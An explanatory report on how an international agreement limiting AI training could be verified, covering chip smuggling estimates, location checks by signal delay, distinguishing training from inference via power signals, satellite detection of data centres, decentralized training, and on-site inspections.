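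The largest prosecution involves Supermicro, an American company that builds servers. The US Department of Justice charged several of its employees with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips. According to the indictment, the buyer was a front company that could not have stored or used so many servers, and brokers sent most of them on to China. Servers worth $510 million allegedly arrived there in April and May 2025 alone. Epoch AI estimates that the case involved about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s, which is half of its total for known cases. The allegations were still unproven when Epoch made this estimate in April 2026. A much smaller case, against Hao Global, led to a plea deal covering 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

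The Supermicro case shows why a record of the first sale is not enough. Each server had a paying customer outside China, so a list of sales would not have revealed the problem. An investigator needed to know whether the buyer had anywhere to put the servers.

A comparison of deliveries with installed chips raised suspicions about another buyer, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, though Epoch AI's model also allows that none did.

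Customs records from two countries can show a similar gap. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so an importer there has less reason to lie to customs than an exporter in Malaysia. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Customs offices can classify or value the same goods differently, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling.

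Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). The sender had declared them as computer components and meant to re-export them to another Asian country. The shipment was worth about 0.4 percent of the gap in the trade data.

Most smuggled chips are probably among the "others" in the ownership table, because Epoch AI assumes that the largest customers kept what they bought. The central smuggling estimate would account for a fifth of that row, and the highest estimate would account for nearly half. It is less clear whether anyone could gather these chips into one large cluster. One dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that Nvidia would not repair a cluster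 of smuggled chips.

Chips can also be useful to a country without ever entering it. ChinaTalk's estimate of the computing capacity available to China includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
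| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The total is about 2.8 million, and more than a third of it is rented. Even a perfect record of where every chip is would not show this rented use, so ChinaTalk wants cloud companies to identify their customers. The smuggling estimate has the widest range relative to its size, and a single discovery can change it. ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of news of the Supermicro case.

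### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A chip could help to report its own location. A trusted server at a known place sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. The server measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum, so if a chip's reply arrives one millisecond after the request is sent, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Light travels about two-thirds as fast in glass fibre, which lowers the limit to 100 kilometres. A cautious inspector would use the 150-kilometre limit, because a cheater might use a radio link, which is faster than fibre. The chip is usually much closer than either limit, since cables rarely run straight and the chip takes time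 to produce its signature.

Suppose an owner declares that some chips are in Singapore, but an inspector suspects they are in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. Even at the speed of light, a signal would take 17 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back. If the chips reply to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, they can't be in Shenzhen. They could still be across the strait in Malaysia, so the method is better at identifying the chips' region than their building, or their country if they are near a border. Owners may prefer this lower precision because it reveals little about their sites.

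An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer. A slow reply could mean that the chip is distant, the network is congested or the owner is hiding something. A chip that has been switched off doesn't reply at all. An agreement would have to specify how often chips must pass the test and what happens when they fail.

The weak point is that someone could extract the secret key from a chip and let a computer near the server answer while the chip is thousands of kilometres away. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that chips probably need better protection against tampering before states could rely on such checks. The method also requires new chips with the necessary functions, or an extra processor beside each existing chip. Owners would have to install that processor, and they could leave it off undeclared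 chips.

Location checks for AI chips have begun as legislative proposals and optional tools. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, proposed requiring location verification for exported AI chips. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed software that could estimate a chip's location. Customers could choose whether to install it, and a smuggler would have no reason to do so. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes American policy as still undecided between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them strictly.

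## Telling a training run from other computing

Knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it is computing. Telling AI training from other computing is similar to telling explosions from earthquakes, as seismologists do. But the amount of other computing is growing, and the country under observation runs part of it, whereas nobody controls earthquakes.

### How many look-alikes there are

In 2023 Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated with 70 percent confidence that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten note that this estimate is probably too low because it leaves out many Chinese and company-owned sites. Newer counts define the sites differently. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025) counts only large data centres that belong to the biggest cloud companies,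 which run websites, storage and business software as well as AI.

| Kind of site | Number |
|---|---|
| Data centres above 10 megawatts, 2023 | 335–1,325 |
| Large data centres of the biggest cloud companies, late 2025 | 1,297 |
| Further large data centres planned, July 2026 | almost 1,500 |
| Cryptocurrency mines in the United States, 2024 | 137 |

The number of planned sites comes from the same firm's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026). The US Energy Information Administration identified the 137 cryptocurrency mines, which have an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, more than twice the IT power of the five largest AI sites together. A single mine can reach 500 megawatts.

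Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital campuses also use a lot of electricity day and night. They could confuse an observer with only electricity records, but a photograph would usually rule them out.

Public documents rarely show whether a data centre is used for AI. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) compiled a list of 9,946 data centres and found specific public evidence of AI use at only 181. It classed the rest as unresolved rather than non-AI, because an owner may have published nothing.

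### One building, two uses

A training step begins with the same calculation as inference, then works backwards to find how each of the model's weights should change. The backward part takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward part, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). The same chips can do both training and inference, so an owner can switch a building from training to inference by loading different software. Switching from inference to training can be harder, because large-scale training needs faster connections between chips than most inference does.

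A site's design would be a useful clue if owners kept training and inference apart. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) describes it as common to build an AI data centre for only one of the two, and Ko and Zhu assume that inference runs on separate, low-power equipment. But records from the Chinese company Alibaba, covering 155,410 AI chips in 17 clusters over 185 days, show training, inference and development work sharing clusters. Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, found that one kind of work in a cluster tended to shrink as another grew, as if they were competing for the same chips. An owner who wanted to hide a training run would also have a good reason to put it in a site declared for inference.

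Some training consists largely of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the computer adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts involves the same calculation as answering a customer. A developer could produce them in one building and adjust the parameters in another, and the first building would look like an inference site. Inference can also produce the examples used to train a different model.

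This creates a problem for the wording of an agreement as well as for detection. If the computing used to generate training material counts towards a limit, inspectors have to find out what happened to the output, which no physical signal shows. If it doesn't count, developers can move more of their training into the exempt category. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training (the later stages in which developers refine a model), a tenth of its limit for a whole training run.

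### What each observation rules out

Outside observations can eliminate many of the look-alikes, but none of them reliably separates training from inference.

| Observation | What it can rule out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Warm equipment | An idle site | Any work with similar cooling |
| Dense cooling equipment | Warehouses, most ordinary data centres | Training, inference, cryptocurrency mining |
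| Steady hourly electricity use | Offices and shops | Training, busy inference, mining, heavy industry |
| Power swings every second or so | Steady industrial plants | Training, some inference, faulty equipment |
| Deliveries of AI chips | Bitcoin mining, which uses other chips | Training, inference |

Network traffic does little to help distinguish a training run from other computing, because the heavy traffic between the run's chips stays inside the site. Koopmanschap and Barten expect only modest and irregular traffic to cross the site's boundary, such as downloads of training data, and an owner could disconnect the training network altogether.

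Hourly electricity use looks more promising, because people ask AI models more questions during the day than at night. Mughees and colleagues compare training to a large industrial plant that runs near full power for days or months, while demand for inference follows daily and weekly habits. But the expected difference is small. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) uses artificial daily profiles in which average demand is 98.7 percent of the peak for training, 92.3 percent for inference and 95.4 percent for a mixture.

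The daily rhythm can be weak. Li estimated that the power demand of Alibaba's fleet averaged 55.8 megawatts and varied by only about 6 percent within a day. Li calculated this from the chips' activity because the records contain no meter readings. Demand varied little partly because a chip serving users draws a lot of power even when it has few requests. In simulations from *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), demand often levelled off when a site was busy, so a popular inference service could look as steady as a training run. An owner could also fill quiet hours with work that isn't urgent.

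### Finding the rhythm with a power meter

More frequent power measurements reveal more because they can pick up the rhythmic power swings of a training run. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether they could use this rhythm to distinguish training from inference with a meter on a site's main power supply.

They had no recordings from a real site, so they simulated some using Ko and Zhu's model of training. In one set, a large training run accounted for nine-tenths of the site's peak power. In the other, inference took its place. Eight small training jobs shared the remaining tenth in both sets. The simulated inference fluctuated strongly but had no fixed rhythm, because inference servers keep adding new requests and removing finished ones.

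A training run's rhythm can drift, for instance when a chip overheats and slows the others down. Kimpson and colleagues therefore divided each five-minute recording into 36 overlapping slices and measured how strongly demand swung at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz. A computer then looked for the path through the slices, with one frequency in each, that had the highest score:

score = (total contrast − total jumps) / number of slices

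The contrast is the logarithm of how far the chosen frequency stands out from the typical level in its slice. The jumps are the changes in frequency between one slice and the next, in steps of 0.0625 hertz. A slowly drifting rhythm scores well because the path can follow it without large jumps, while random fluctuations score badly because their strongest frequency keeps changing.

With a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the method detected at least 96 percent of the training runs, even when the rhythm drifted a great deal. The detection rate of a simpler test for a fixed frequency fell from 98 percent to 23 percent with moderate drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, because detection dropped to 33 percent with only one.

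These results apply to a meter at the site, which the host would normally have to allow. A sensor elsewhere on the grid would receive a weaker signal, mixed with every other customer's power demand. Measurements on real chips have also distinguished training from other work, with 97 percent accuracy in Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, and 98 percent in Rahman and Tajdari's study. These measurements require access to the inside of the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written before these studies, judged that it would probably be difficult to tell from power use what kind of work chips were doing if a state was trying to hide it.

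The meter detects a rhythm, whatever the cause. Inference can also produce a rhythm, for example when a company processes a large batch of documents overnight or sets servers aside to read in long prompts. Kimpson and colleagues designed their own model of inference and have not checked it against recordings from real sites, so the actual false-alarm rate could be much higher than 1 percent. The method is also designed only for training in which the chips work in step. A building that only generates attempts for reinforcement learning might have no such rhythm, and batteries could remove the rhythm from a building that has one.

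### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose there are 1,000 large sites, five of which are running forbidden training. A test catches 90 percent of violators and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other sites:

true alarms = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

false alarms = 995 × 0.05 ≈ 50

The test flags about 54 sites, and only one in twelve of them is a violator. A government could not reasonably accuse another on this evidence. But the test would help in deciding where to send inspectors, since they would have to visit 54 sites instead of 1,000 to find four or five of the violators.

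A second test helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Another test of the same quality, applied to the flagged sites, would leave about four violators and two or three innocent sites. Nuclear monitoring benefits from this, because an earthquake that resembles an explosion releases no radioactive xenon. The signals from a data centre are less independent. A large inference site has the same dense cooling, steady demand and AI chips as a training site, so it is likely to pass the same tests.

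Repeated measurements can reduce random errors. If each five-minute recording had a 1 percent false-alarm rate, 995 sites with no training run would produce nearly 2,900 false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined a day's recordings into one decision and set the false-alarm rate for the whole day at 0.1 percent. This method still detected 87 percent of runs that used the most effective disguise they had found, which varies the amount of work in each training step. In small experiments, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93 percent more computing.

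At those rates, the 1,000 sites would produce about four true alarms and one false one. But if 2 percent of the innocent sites ran inference with a training-like rhythm, they would add about 20 false alarms, and only one flagged site in six would be a violator. Watching those sites for longer wouldn't help, because the rhythm would still be there.

Nuclear tests are much rarer among seismic events than violations are in this example. About 7,700 seismic events of magnitude 4.0 or more occur each year, so a false-alarm rate of 5 percent would mean about 380 false alarms a year, but the National Research Council counted fewer than about one seriously puzzling event a year. Seismologists can do so well because earthquakes and explosions move rock in different ways, and a tester who disguises a bomb still can't make nearby earthquakes behave more like explosions.

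The owner of a data centre can alter the rhythm of a training run, mix training with inference in the same building, or give inference a training-like rhythm so that inspectors waste their visits. Training and inference differ in how the owner uses the chips, and a new training method can change the difference that a test relies on. The background of inference is also likely to grow. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) estimates that inference uses less than half of AI's energy today but will overtake training.

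### Limiting capacity instead of training

States could avoid much of this problem by limiting computing capacity instead of training. Wasil and colleagues think a rough measurement of energy use might be enough to reveal data centres above an agreed size. Under such a limit, an observer who found an undeclared site with 100,000 AI chips would not need to know what the chips were doing. The observer would still have to rule out cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centres, but that is easier than telling training from inference.

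*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that energy use alone gives only a loose upper bound on how much hidden computing a site could have done. The limit should therefore apply to installed hardware rather than to computing inferred from an electricity meter.

Two of the proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and also ban computing speeds above a fixed level. The levels are 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 10,000 H100s, and 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about 100,000. If a site at the limit averages 40 percent of its maximum speed, the time it needs to reach the banned total is:

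time = 10²⁷ / (0.4 × maximum speed)

At the lower speed limit, reaching the training limit would take about eight years. Few developers would wait that long, so the speed limit would largely enforce the training limit by itself. At the higher speed limit, it would take less than ten months, so inspectors would still need some way to recognise training.

The lower limit would require governments to close or break up the largest data centres, including those that serve customers. Colossus 2 has almost 150 times the permitted capacity, and the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 would have filled about 2,000 sites of the permitted size. A limit on each country's total capacity would let large sites stay open, but checking it would depend on an accurate count of chips.

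A limit on computing capacity restricts useful inference along with dangerous training, and it doesn't control what owners do with the chips they are permitted. Each time better algorithms force states to lower the limit, they lose more useful inference. That loss would matter less if inference itself became dangerous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that future agreements may have to cover inference and post-training too.

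A milder rule would allow large sites but require their owners to declare them and accept monitoring. The thresholds in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison are far lower for this kind of rule: 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and, in the strictest proposal, 16 H100s. Outside observers would only have to find undeclared sites, while inspectors with access would check what the declared ones were computing. But a state would have to open far more of its data centres to foreign inspectors than under a ban on the largest, and with a 16-chip threshold, outside observers would have to look for sites that fit in a small room.

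## How small or divided a facility can be and still be found

The strictest of these rules would cover sites with as few as 16 chips, but outsiders can enforce a rule from a distance only against sites they can find. The test-ban network's stated detection limit is an explosion equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT. The nearest equivalent for AI is Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection becomes much harder below that threshold. The largest sites are more than a hundred times bigger than the threshold, but some proposed limits apply to training runs that a one-megawatt site could carry out.

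### Why small sites look ordinary

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the cooling equipment that sites of three sizes would need.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where similar equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large commercial buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
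| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Small outdoor condensers | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

Large, distinctive cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 megawatts, so the owner of a one-megawatt site buys the same kind of chiller as a hospital. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its outdoor units look like ordinary air conditioning.

The clue to a 10-megawatt facility is that it has more cooling equipment than is normal for a building its size. Its computers need only about 2,000 square metres of floor. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual.

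This clue is weaker than the percentages make it seem. The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, and 3 percent of the smaller ones is well over 100,000, so an analyst would have to notice that a tower was too big for its building. One fan like those at Google's Omaha site can remove about 15 megawatts of heat, enough to cool an entire small facility. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside.

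Electricity records become less useful as facilities get smaller. Pilz and Heim estimate that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of other businesses, such as cold stores and supermarkets, use about as much power as the smallest of these data centres.

### The test behind the 10-megawatt figure

The estimate rests largely on one experiment. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a computer program that tries to recognise data centres in images. It found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

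Four sites are too few to establish how well the program works on small data centres. A program that recognises 53 percent of them would still miss four in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.47⁴), so this one might recognise half of all small sites and have been unlucky. The sample also had no site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, and that it doesn't set a lower bound because intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure could also be too optimistic, because recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than finding one in a whole country. In a search that large, even a low rate of false alarms would produce a long list of warehouses to check. Public sources may not help. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centres are so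 obscure that they appear in no news report, rumour or database.

Ten megawatts is best understood as the size at which a data centre starts to look different from other buildings. A data centre probably has to be larger than that for a search to find it reliably, but nobody has measured the size needed.

### Limits in proposed agreements

Whether this is good enough depends on the size of the runs that an agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals with a specific limit on total FLOP, all from 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets the lowest limit. The others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

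The time that a site needs to reach a limit is:

time = FLOP limit / (number of chips × 0.4 × 10¹⁵)

The table assumes, as before, that each chip averages 40 percent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At that rate, a thousand chips do 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The last two columns give the number of chips that would reach each ban's threshold in the same 29 days, and their approximate power.

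| Proposal | Ban above, FLOP | Monitoring or licences above, FLOP | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 1,000 | 1 megawatt |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none given | 10,000 | 10 megawatts |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 1,000,000 | 1 gigawatt |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 1,000,000 | 1 gigawatt |

Satellites could help enforce a ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, since a developer in a hurry would need one of the largest sites in the world. The site needed for a 10²⁵ FLOP run is at the edge of what satellites can detect, and the site needed for a 10²⁴ FLOP run is much too small.

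A developer willing to wait longer needs fewer chips. With 1,000 chips, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about nine and a half months. A hundred chips could do 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time, so a site in a shipping container could break the strictest ban within a year. Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve these times. A 10-megawatt site running for a year could do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than ten times Al Ramiah and colleagues' limit.

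Scher and colleagues propose finding AI chips through supply records, mandatory reports, intelligence and inspections, rather than relying on satellites, and then gathering the chips in monitored buildings. They consider this practical because the chips are expensive and specialised, and leading models need thousands of them.

### How better algorithms lower the bar

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. In late 2025, some models not far behind the leaders were only slightly above that limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, had taken about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. By the same formula, a one-megawatt site with 1,000 H100s could in less than four months do as much computing as DeepSeek-R1 needed.

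Better algorithms could force an agreement to lower its compute limit over time, as Baker points out. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP a few years from now will be more capable, perhaps much more capable, than one trained with the same amount today.

Chips improve too, so a building of a given size can do more computing. Assume that the computing needed for some ability halves every year. If computing per watt also doubles every two years, as it has at the record sites, the power needed to reach that ability in a given time falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. A run that requires 100 megawatts today would need only 10 in a little over two years.

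The detection threshold for nuclear tests doesn't have this problem, because a one-kiloton bomb releases the same energy every year. Scher and colleagues would try to slow the change by restricting research into better algorithms. But researchers can do this work in an ordinary office, so the plan relies on interviews and whistleblowers to verify the restriction.

### Training one model at several sites

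The estimates so far are for a run in one building. Developers have had good reason to keep runs in one place, because the chips normally exchange results after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that if ordinary home connections carried that traffic, at about 60 megabits a second, training a model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) would take about 5,000 years.

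Researchers have reduced the traffic by letting sites work alone for longer. In a method called DiLoCo, published in 2023, each site has its own copy of the model and trains it on different data for *H* steps. The sites then compare how far each copy has moved from the common starting point:

average change = [(old − new₁) + (old − new₂) + … + (old − newₘ)] / *m*

Here *m* is the number of sites. The sites use this average to update the shared model, and each continues from the updated model. They can exchange data every 500 steps instead of every step with only a small loss of quality.

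The sites can also compress what they send. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Anyone could join, and most participants needed only a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. The participants exchanged changes to the model every 30 steps and sent only the largest 1/64 of them, in a very short number format. This reduced each transmission from 288 gigabytes to about 2, which a 60-megabit connection can send in under five minutes.

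Covenant-72B was the largest run of its kind when it appeared in March 2026. A common rule is that training takes six FLOP for each parameter and each token, or piece of text:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

That is almost half the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, and nearly 50 times the level at which they would require monitoring. The model scored 67.1 percent on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on almost twice as much text. The internet-trained model did worse on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues caution that the models' data and training methods differed. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so the result doesn't show that internet training can produce anything close to today's leading models.

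At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much computing as leading models. Their computing had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models. Epoch AI considers much larger runs technically feasible but doubts that volunteer networks can gather enough chips to catch up this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is too little for a leading model but twice Al Ramiah and colleagues' limit. A government that already owned enough chips would not need volunteers.

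Google has developed the method for a different reason, to keep training going when chips fail. In a very large run some chip is always failing, and in conventional training one failure can stop all the other chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google DeepMind and Google Research, 2026) describes a way to divide the chips into groups that never wait for one another. A central program collects each group's changes to the model and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, 16 such groups spent 86 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 40 percent for a single group. The real experiments used only about a thousand chips, but the models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones.

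According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way in four regions of the United States also performed as well as one trained at a single site. The connections carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and the run needed 236 times less bandwidth than conventional training.

Other results are less encouraging for anyone who wants to divide a run. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026), three supercomputers trained one small model. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, was 34.7, substantially worse than the 28.2 of a model trained in one place. With 1,000 steps between exchanges, communication added only 6 percent to the work, so slow connections were not the main problem. The three machines had different hardware and job queues, so a purpose-built network might do better.

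Memory is another constraint. If every site holds a full copy of the model, the site with the least memory limits the model's size. For models made of many specialised parts, called experts, *FoMoE* (2026) proposes avoiding this limit by keeping different experts at different sites.

Reinforcement learning is easier to divide, because a computer can generate attempts at a task without exchanging data with other computers at every step. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project, the company Prime Intellect refined an existing 32-billion-parameter model using attempts generated by more than 800 participants. Generating the attempts took four times as much computing as adjusting the model.

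Companies with their own fibre-optic cables can link sites without any of these compromises. Google trained Gemini 2.5 in several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a design for a 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of cable. The sites would exchange results after every step, about every five seconds. Light would travel the cable in 24 milliseconds, so nearly all of the exchange time would be spent sending data. At 6 million gigabits a second, an exchange would take less than a quarter of a second and lengthen the run by at most 5 percent. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres.

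This design is meant to get around power shortages. It doesn't make a run harder to find, since even its smallest site would draw 300 megawatts. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough electricity, because these are simpler to operate.

### What division does to a limit on each building

A nuclear tester can't avoid the 500-tonne limit by splitting a test into smaller explosions. Ten 100-tonne explosions don't show whether a one-kiloton design works, because the energy has to come from one device at one moment. An AI developer, however, can spread the computing for a training run across many places and many months, so a limit on the size of each building would not limit the size of a run.

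The price of dividing a run is some extra computing. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computing by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, *n* sites need this many times as much computing as one:

computing needed = 1.5^(log₈ *n*)

The table applies this to a run equivalent to 10²⁵ FLOP at a single site, with 10,000 H100s in total.

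| Sites | Chips at each | Power of each | Computing needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 1.0 times | 29 days |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 1.6 times | 45 days |
| 100 | 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 2.5 times | 71 days |

These figures are rough, because Epoch AI's extrapolation to 10,000 participants goes far beyond the experiments, and a large model might not fit on 100 chips. But the penalty would have to be many times larger to prevent a determined state from dividing a run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that large centralised sites have appealed to regulators because they are easy to detect and have few owners. Dividing a run makes it harder to detect, even if one government owns all the sites. If outsiders own some of them, it also increases the number of owners.

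Dividing a training run can also remove the shared rhythm in power demand that a utility might notice across several sites. Sites that train independently for hundreds of steps don't have to run in sync. Each site's power demand may still have its own rhythm, but that rhythm wouldn't link it to the other sites.

More sites do mean more chances of discovery. If outsiders have a chance *q* of finding any one site, and the sites don't share the same weaknesses, the chance of finding at least one of *n* is:

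1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

When *q* is 5 percent, the chance of finding at least one site is 40 percent for ten sites and more than 99 percent for 100. But finding one site might not expose the whole run. An inspector who discovered 100 chips in a container would have found only 1 percent of it, and a university might own a similar cluster for innocent reasons. The discovery would matter more if the agreement required owners to declare even small clusters, because having undeclared chips would then be a violation.

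*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that without an agreement, large runs would probably take place in a few big data centres, but a ban would push violators towards dividing them. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor sites of around 5,000 chips that would otherwise be too small to matter. Twenty such sites could, by the same formula, do the equivalent of a 10²⁶ FLOP run in less than two months, and each would draw only about 5 megawatts.

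### Deliberate concealment

The 10-megawatt estimate applies to sites whose owners don't try to hide them. A government that did try could raise the threshold, as a nuclear tester can by muffling an explosion. Wasil and colleagues think remote methods could plausibly detect large sites, but would work less well if owners disguised them or spread the computing across smaller ones. The disagreement is about how large a site could be and still stay secret.

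Epoch AI points out that the largest data centres need massive chillers to keep billions of dollars' worth of equipment from overheating, and that these chillers are hard to hide. *Introducing Plan A*, a 2026 essay about a proposed American-Chinese agreement, says giant data centres are the size of small cities and use as much electricity. Thousands of people also know something about such a site, including builders, engineers, suppliers and neighbours. If each of 1,000 people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in a given year, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one did. With 50 people, the chance would be only 5 percent.

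Wasil and colleagues suggest raising those odds with rewards and legal protection. The American programme for reporting securities fraud pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. But a government that ran its own secret project could stop its employees from contacting anyone, and regular interviews with them would need its consent.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious about middle-sized sites. They think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, partly because there are enough chips without a known owner to fill many such sites. This range is a judgement, since they describe concealment as under-investigated.

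The AI Futures Project, which developed Plan A, reached a broadly similar view by estimating how many chips a country could divert. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that investigators could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a more detailed estimate that if China began diverting chips a year before an agreement, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That range is an 80 percent interval and assumes both governments are competent.

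If the world now has about 43 million H100-equivalents, that share would be 43,000 to 600,000. The project's median is higher, at 1.5 million, because its scenario assumes a much larger world stock by the time of the agreement. That figure also doesn't count the chance of discovery after the diversion. The project's researchers disagreed about the modelling and remain very uncertain. The diverted chips would not have to be in one place.

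Tracking every new chip from the factory would stop a hidden stock from growing, but the chips already in it would keep working. In a year, 10,000 hidden H100s could do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 100,000 could do 1.3 × 10²⁷. Even the smaller stock could break the bans at 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ many times over, but only the largest sites in Koopmanschap and Barten's range could reach a 10²⁷ threshold within a year.

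## What instruments on site could establish

Outsiders who find a data centre can only estimate how many chips it contains and what those chips are doing. An inspector inside the building can count the chips, measure the power each one draws and check the owner's records of their work. The last step in verifying the test ban also requires access to the site, because a seismic network can locate a suspicious event but can't prove that it was nuclear.

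### The test ban's own inspections

CTBTO (2025) quotes its head, Robert Floyd, as saying that "the final confirmation must still come from what is found on the ground". CTBTO's *On-site inspection* describes how inspections would work once the treaty is in force. A member state requests an inspection, and the organisation's Executive Council decides whether to approve it. If it does, the suspected state cannot refuse. The team must reach that state's border within six days of the request and submit a first report within 25 days of the approval. It can search up to 1,000 square kilometres for up to 60 days, or 130 in exceptional cases.

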